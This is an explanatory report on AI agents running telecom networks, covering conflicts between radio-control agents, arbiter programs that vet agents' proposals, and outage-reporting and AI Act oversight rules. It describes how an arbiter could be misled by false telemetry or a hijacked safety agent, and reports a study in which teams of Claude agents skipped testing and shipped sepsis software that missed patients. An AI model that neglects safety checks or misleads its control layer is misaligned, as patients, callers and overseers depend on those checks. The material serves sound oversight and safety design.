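Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, produced a similar loop on a 5G test system with simulated radio signals. One agent protected a group of customers from delay by reserving more capacity for them. The other treated spare capacity as waste and cut the total, which increased the delay again. The swings didn't occur when either agent ran alone. Both agents followed simple rules, so the fault lay in how they interacted, and a more capable model in either one might not have prevented it.

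Old measurements make the swings larger. If an agent acts every *T* seconds in steps of size δ, and its measurements are τ seconds late, it overshoots by at least

δ × ⌈τ / T⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, an agent that adds two blocks of capacity every five seconds, using measurements that are 15 seconds old, will add at least six blocks too many before it sees the effect of the first step.

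### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group that writes the Open RAN specifications, recognises three types of conflict. The examples below come from *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) and *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026).

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications want different values for the same setting | Two applications both change how much radio capacity a group of customers gets |
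| Indirect | Applications change different settings that affect the same result | One tilts an antenna, which disrupts the handovers between cells that another is trying to improve |
| Implicit | A change has a side effect that isn't obvious from the settings | One changes a cell's bandwidth, which alters how much capacity another has to share out |

The two agents on the shopping street are in direct conflict, since both control whether B is on. Software can detect this by comparing their requests. To detect an indirect conflict, it also needs a record of which settings affect which results.

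According to *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, the official definitions make the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts hard to understand. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) use a practical distinction in which a conflict is indirect if the operator's records already link the setting to the result, and implicit if they don't. An operator therefore can't look up an implicit conflict in advance and has to discover the link through testing or after service has got worse.

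The O-RAN Alliance's first technical report on resolving conflicts covers only those between xApps in the fast controller, according to the Alliance's *74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024*. An rApp that plans energy use for the evening could still clash with an xApp that adjusts power every second. In their survey of 106 papers, Wadud and colleagues found significant gaps in research on conflicts between control layers, and in checks on whether a resolution worked.

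### Tolerate, wait or overrule

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to give one application priority, as T-Mobile does when it lets Dynamic CX override its energy-saving program. Operators can also test applications together before installing them and reject pairs that clash badly. But Hashemi Natanzi and Tang object that advance testing suits programs with fixed behaviour, whereas an agent may later act differently because of what it has learned or remembered.

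*Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (2026) calls agents compatible if at least one state of the network satisfies all their goals. It proposes letting compatible agents share control of a setting, and giving one agent priority only if the agents' goals can't be met together. On the shopping street, lowering the energy agent's threshold has much the same effect as sharing control.

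Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz add the option of waiting. In their main example, one application asks for one decibel more transmit power to improve coverage, while another asks for one decibel less to save energy. The operator wants a signal of at least −95 dBm (values closer to zero are stronger), and predictions of the signal are rarely wrong by more than 3.36 decibels. That gives three responses:

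- **−91.64 dBm or stronger:** allow both requests, since the signal should stay above the minimum even if the prediction is off.
- **Between −98.36 and −91.64 dBm:** hold back the power cut and wait for the next measurement. If the doubt lasts too long, treat it as a conflict that needs resolving.
- **Weaker than −98.36 dBm:** step in and reduce or block the power cut.

In a simulation with 13 base stations, this avoided 30% of unnecessary interventions. It also improved the radio equipment's energy efficiency by 2.6% compared with leaving conflicts alone.

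### One arbiter for every change

An operator can also require every agent to send its proposals to one arbiter, a program that controls which changes reach the network. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's arbiter accepts a proposal only if the result stays within set limits, nobody has changed the same setting too recently, and the change is large enough to matter. The wait between changes to a setting must be longer than the measurement delay, so that each agent sees the effect of the last change before making another. If proposals clash, the arbiter puts protecting promised service before saving energy.

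The arbiter cut the average swing from 8.4 of the cell's 51 blocks of radio capacity to 0.4. It also almost eliminated periods when the other customers were starved of capacity. But it didn't reduce the delay for the customers the first agent was trying to protect, since an arbiter can stop conflicts between agents but can't add capacity to the cell.

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *xTRUCE*, built an arbiter for language-model agents and assumed that any proposal might be wrong. Agents submit only target results, such as a certain data rate, and the arbiter computes the settings. It never breaks physical limits or the operator's fixed rules. If it can't meet every target, it relaxes the least important ones first and sends the agents feedback on which limit prevented the targets from being met. Agents running on ChatGPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 used this feedback to correct impossible requests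 within three rounds. The protected services kept working even when many proposals were badly wrong.

Like any checker, the arbiter could let an agent switch off cell B if nobody had written a limit to protect the side street. It also relies on network measurements, so false telemetry could mislead both the arbiter and the agents. It controls only the changes that pass through it. Xia and colleagues don't deal with conflicts between rApps, for example, or with checking which application sent a proposal.

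An arbiter is also an attractive target, because whoever controls it controls every agent's changes. An operator can reduce that risk by keeping it a small, ordinary program that accepts proposals only in a fixed format and never reads tickets or logs. It still needs a safe response for when it fails. Xia and colleagues keep a verified action ready in case the arbiter can't finish its calculation in time.

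### When each agent leaves safety to another

Agents that share a goal can still fail as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. None of the tasks involved telecoms, and all the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With the older Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.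 But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An operator therefore can't judge how safe a team will be from how its model behaves when working alone, or from how a team did on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they discovered this. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker on the news task.

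Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only sometimes. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and permitted to change any part of it.

AT&T's chain of network agents divides its work in a similar way. Each agent could do its own part well while none checks whether emergency calls still connect. The sepsis result suggests explicitly giving one agent that job, though nobody has tested this on a network. Giving that agent permission to make changes would be dangerous, because an attacker who misled it could reach every device. An operator could instead let it test the whole service and halt any change, but not make changes itself. Tricking it would then usually just delay a change, though delaying an urgent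 repair can also do harm.

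## What do regulators require?

Telecom operators have mostly the same legal duties whether a person, a script or an AI agent causes an outage. They must report the outage, keep emergency calls working and secure their networks. The European Union also has AI-specific rules that may cover some network agents, but the relevant ones don't apply until December 2027.

### Duties that apply whoever made the change

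Two months after the Rogers outage, Canada's large operators agreed, under government pressure, to carry each other's emergency calls, help each other restore service and keep the public informed during major failures. That was an agreement between companies, not a regulation, but in early 2023 the CRTC issued a legally binding interim order giving operators two hours to notify the regulator of a major outage and 14 days to report on its cause.

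Australian operators must carry emergency calls to Triple Zero and, if calls fail, check that the callers are safe. Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties over an outage in November 2023, partly because it had skipped hundreds of these checks. It would have to make the same checks if an AI agent's mistake caused calls to fail.

These duties concern the results of a failure and leave operators to decide how to prevent one. *Telstra outage sparks call for enforceable reliability standards* (Davis, 2026) reports that, after the investigation of Telstra's July 2026 outage, the consumer body ACCAN called for enforceable standards on how operators staff and manage critical systems. ACCAN's chief executive, Carol Bennett, objected that such an important function had no clear owner. A rule about ownership would also matter for agents, because a named team would still be responsible for the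 date on Telstra's clocks if an agent maintained them.

### Verizon's unexplained "software issue"

On 14 January 2026, an outage at the US operator Verizon lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers. Many phones went into SOS mode, in which they can make only emergency calls. Verizon blamed a software issue and saw no sign of a cyberattack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’*. Two days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security requested a briefing in its *Letter to Verizon* (2026) and complained that the company had not sufficiently explained the cause.

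The US regulator, the FCC, opened its inquiry with a notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information on Effects of January* (2026). The FCC asked the public whether 911 calls had gone through, whether anyone had been harmed, and how well Verizon had kept people informed. It did not ask about the cause or about automation, which is understandable because customers wouldn't know and Verizon has to explain the cause to the FCC separately.

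Comments closed on 16 March. The FCC published its detailed report on AT&T's 2024 outage within five months, but there is apparently still no comparable report on Verizon's. Nothing public suggests that an agent was involved in Verizon's outage, though the public explanation, a "software issue", could describe a faulty update, a bad script or an agent's edit equally well.

### What outage reports leave out

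FCC rules require an operator to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes:

user-minutes = users affected × minutes of outage

An outage that cuts off 30,000 people for half an hour is large enough that the operator must report it to the FCC. Failures that affect 911 centres have separate reporting criteria. The operator has two hours to notify the agency and 30 days to submit a final report, which must cover the cause. The rules don't require the operator to report whether a person or an AI agent chose the change that caused the outage.

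Small mistakes can also go unreported because each one falls below the threshold. Suppose an agent sets an antenna's tilt wrongly and cuts off 2,000 people for an hour, which is 120,000 user-minutes. If it made 50 such mistakes a year at different sites, customers would lose six million user-minutes and the operator might never have to file a report. The threshold makes sense for separate accidents, but an agent could act on the same misunderstanding for months without any single outage reaching it.

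Disasters create another gap. When the FCC activates its disaster reporting system, operators that report there on time don't have to file ordinary outage reports. The disaster forms cover the state of equipment and the effect on subscribers, according to the FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026). *Resilient Networks* also abolished the final report that operators had to file afterwards. If an agent broke part of a network during a hurricane, the operator might therefore never have to explain the agent's part.

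Even a complete report would usually not be public, because the FCC presumes that both kinds of report are confidential. Government agencies that need the information can get access, but other operators can't learn from these reports how an agent failed. The FCC already publishes anonymous totals from its disaster reports and could do the same for outages that involved agents.

### Britain's two-person rule

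The United Kingdom comes closest to requiring approval before an agent changes a network. The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 require operators to ensure that one authorised person proposes, and another responsible person approves, "significant or manual changes to security critical functions". Security critical functions are those that could materially affect the proper operation of the whole network or a large part of it. UK law also defines a security compromise to include anything that harms a network's availability or performance, so an agent's unintentional mistake can count as one.

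Deleting the filter at Rogers would very probably have needed this approval under British law. Under the most natural reading of the rule, an agent can't replace either of the two people, but it could presumably prepare the change for them.

The rule is less clear for smaller edits. It covers every manual change to a critical function but only significant automated ones. That distinction suits scripts, which engineers can test before using. An agent may compose a new command each time, so its edits can be as unpredictable as a person's. If an operator classes such an edit as automated and insignificant, nobody has to approve it. Review also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. Britain would require only one reviewer, and three people missed the fault in the Optus procedure.

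A government code of practice explains how operators can meet their security duties. It recommends giving administrators temporary access, tied to a ticket with a specific purpose. The same approach would suit an agent's credentials. An operator doesn't break the law merely by departing from the code, but the regulator, Ofcom, takes the code into account. Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaching the duties themselves.

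### When is an agent a safety component?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include AI that a provider intends as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks. An agent doesn't fall into this category just because a telecom operator uses it.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes two ways an AI system can qualify as a safety component. Its purpose may be to prevent harm to health, safety or property, or it may have another purpose but endanger them if it fails. The second criterion could cover many agents, since a bad edit to the core network can block emergency calls.

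However, the Act's preamble is narrower. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure's physical integrity, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. It excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Applying both texts to network agents gives these tentative answers:

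| Agent's job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect emergency calls when a gateway fails | Probably | Its purpose is to protect people |
| Edit routes in the core network | Unclear | A failure could block emergency calls, but protecting people isn't its direct purpose |
| Add capacity at a Christmas market | Probably not | Its purpose is better service, and most failures would only slow phones down |
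| Detect intruders and do nothing else | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act classifies an agent that edits core routes as high-risk. This is the most important case because such an agent's mistakes can affect the largest part of the network. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) can't settle the question, since they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

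The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that adding a human approver doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including ones that only do preparatory work. An agent that collects logs for an engineer might qualify. The exemption would be harder to argue for an agent that drafts the exact edit, since the draft can determine what the engineer does.

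The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date for stand-alone systems such as these to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act exempts high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An operator could therefore avoid the duties for some time by deploying an agent before then, though replacing its language model might count as a significant change.

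### What human oversight would involve

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk agent to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the agent's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

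The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. An agent could repeatedly adjust the tilt of antennas, as long as a supervisor was watching and could step in. This is sensible for small adjustments, but a supervisor may not have time to step in when an agent changes a core router. At Rogers, the core began to fail two minutes after the edit.

Stopping an agent safely can also be difficult. The Act requires a stop function that halts the system "in a safe state". If an agent has changed three of five routers, halting it at once may leave the network worse off than letting it finish. The provider would have to decide in advance whether the agent should complete the change or restore the first three.

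High-risk systems must also keep logs automatically, which would help investigators find out what an agent did. Providers must report serious incidents, including a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, unless other EU law already requires equivalent reports. A 26-hour outage might not count as irreversible, but a death that the agent caused would be a serious incident either way.

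### Network security duties under NIS2

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already covers public telecom networks of any size through national laws. It requires operators to manage risks to their systems, including risks from accidents. Their measures must include access control, backups, recovery plans and the security of suppliers. At least some of these measures would probably have to cover an agent with access to an operator's routers. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be liable if the company breaches its duties.

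After a significant incident, an operator must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The final report covers the likely root cause but has no required field for AI involvement, so an operator could leave out an agent's role in the incident.

NIS2 doesn't require automatic rollback or human approval of each change. More detailed EU rules require some companies, such as cloud and domain name providers, to document configuration changes and, depending on the risk, test them first. Those rules don't cover telecom networks as such. An operator that also sells cloud services may therefore have stricter written rules for changes to its cloud than for changes to its mobile core.

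### Guidance and industry certificates

Security agencies give more specific advice than most laws do, but it is not binding. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published principles for using AI in the control systems of critical infrastructure. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to plan for the AI to fail safely. The principles mainly cover industrial equipment, so applying them to a router takes some interpretation.

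The telecom industry is also developing its own schemes. In September 2026 the TM Forum urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). A week later the TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture launched a benchmark for network agents (TelecomTV, 2026, *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex*). The two also plan a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification (Telecompaper, *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*).

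TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes a related project that aims to make an agent's actions provable. It has four parts:

- **Identity:** only approved agents can connect.
- **Policy:** software checks each action against the agent's limits.
- **Observability:** staff can see what the agent does across all the systems it uses.
- **Evidence:** the system keeps proof of critical decisions for auditors.

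At the railway station, such a record could show which agent tilted the antenna, which rule allowed it and what happened next. This would answer questions that current outage reports leave open. It would be especially useful when several companies' agents work together. TM Forum, describing another of its projects, says there is now "no consistent evidence trail that survives a handoff". There also seems to be demand for proof. According to Developing Telecoms, TM Forum's chief executive said that 72% of enterprises claim high trust in how their agents work, but only 18% can offer evidence fit for a regulator.

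Proof that an agent stayed within its limits doesn't show that the limits were safe. At Rogers, the engineer who deleted the filter was following an approved procedure, so a perfect record would have shown an authorised person making an authorised change. The TM Forum project aims to get agents into production within hours. That may be long enough to check an agent's identity and permissions, but far too short to show that serious failures are rare. The project gave a demonstration in June 2026 and won a TM Forum award, but neither the demonstration nor the award was an independent test.

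*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operator alliance NGMN, puts today's automation at Level 2 or 3 and calls on the industry to agree on how to establish trust.

### Who answers for the agent?

Telecom regulators generally hold the operator responsible. A Nokia engineer locked the gateway at Optus, but Optus had the duty to carry its customers' emergency calls. An operator can require its supplier by contract to pay for an agent's mistakes, but the duty stays with the operator.

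The AI Act spreads responsibility more widely, and contracts and advertising affect how. Suppose a vendor builds a high-risk network agent on another company's language model:

- **The vendor** sells the agent for that use, so it is normally the provider and has the main duties for design, testing and documentation.
- **The operator** is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, supervise the agent and keep its logs.
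- **The model developer** must give the vendor technical information about a general-purpose model. It isn't automatically the provider of every agent built on it.

The third role depends partly on what the developer tells its customers. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, under the Commission's draft guidance the high-risk duties apply to a multi-purpose model or agent platform unless the company offering it consistently excludes high-risk uses in its documentation, marketing and contracts. A developer that advertised its model for emergency-call routing couldn't avoid those duties by banning high-risk uses in the contract.

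If an operator gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job that its maker excluded, the operator becomes the provider under the Act. It would then have to document and test a system built on a model it can't fully inspect. Operators therefore have good reason to agree on the intended use with the supplier before connecting an agent to the network.

New EU product liability rules will let people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants will still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which could be difficult if a faulty agent, a missing route limit and a phone's slow search for another network all contributed to a failed call. The rules don't cover an operator's lost revenue, so whether it can recover that money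 depends mainly on its contracts.

### Specific rules or duties about outcomes?

Supporters of outcome-based duties can point out that these duties apply to agents without any new law. A caller who can't reach an ambulance suffers the same harm whether an engineer or an agent caused the fault. Detailed rules may also become outdated quickly or make operators use a poor safeguard. For example, requiring human approval for every change an agent makes would delay even small antenna adjustments. Operators know their own networks and can choose better safeguards.

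This argument works only if a failure costs the operator enough. Suppose an agent saves a company $5 million a year but adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a national outage. The outage would cost customers $1 billion and the company $100 million, including fines. (These figures are invented.)

| | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Company | 1% × $100 million = $1 million |
| Customers | 1% × $1 billion = $10 million |

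The company gains $4 million a year on average by using the agent, even though the total expected harm is more than twice the saving. The agent would become a bad investment only if an outage cost the company over $500 million. Britain's maximum fine could reach that level for a very large operator, but the penalty Optus paid over its 2023 outage was far lower. Severe outages are also rare, so a company may use a dangerous agent for years before a penalty gives it a reason to stop.

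Specific rules are most justified where a mistake could disable the whole network. A regulator could require a second person's approval for an agent's changes to core routing, a management network that works when the core is down, and a tested way to restore the old settings. These rules wouldn't depend on which model an agent uses, so they should mostly remain useful as models change. They would be excessive for changes to a single antenna, where limits on the agent's permissions can contain the damage.

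Better reporting would be cheaper than any of these and would help regulators decide whether they need the others. An outage report could record separately who or what proposed, approved and carried out the change. A single box marked "AI involved" would be too vague, because an engineer may type a command that an agent drafted, and an agent may carry out a plan that an engineer wrote. Regulators could also collect yearly totals of agents' changes and reversals, including those too small to report individually. Without the number of successful changes, regulators can't tell from a count of failures whether agents make more mistakes than engineers do.
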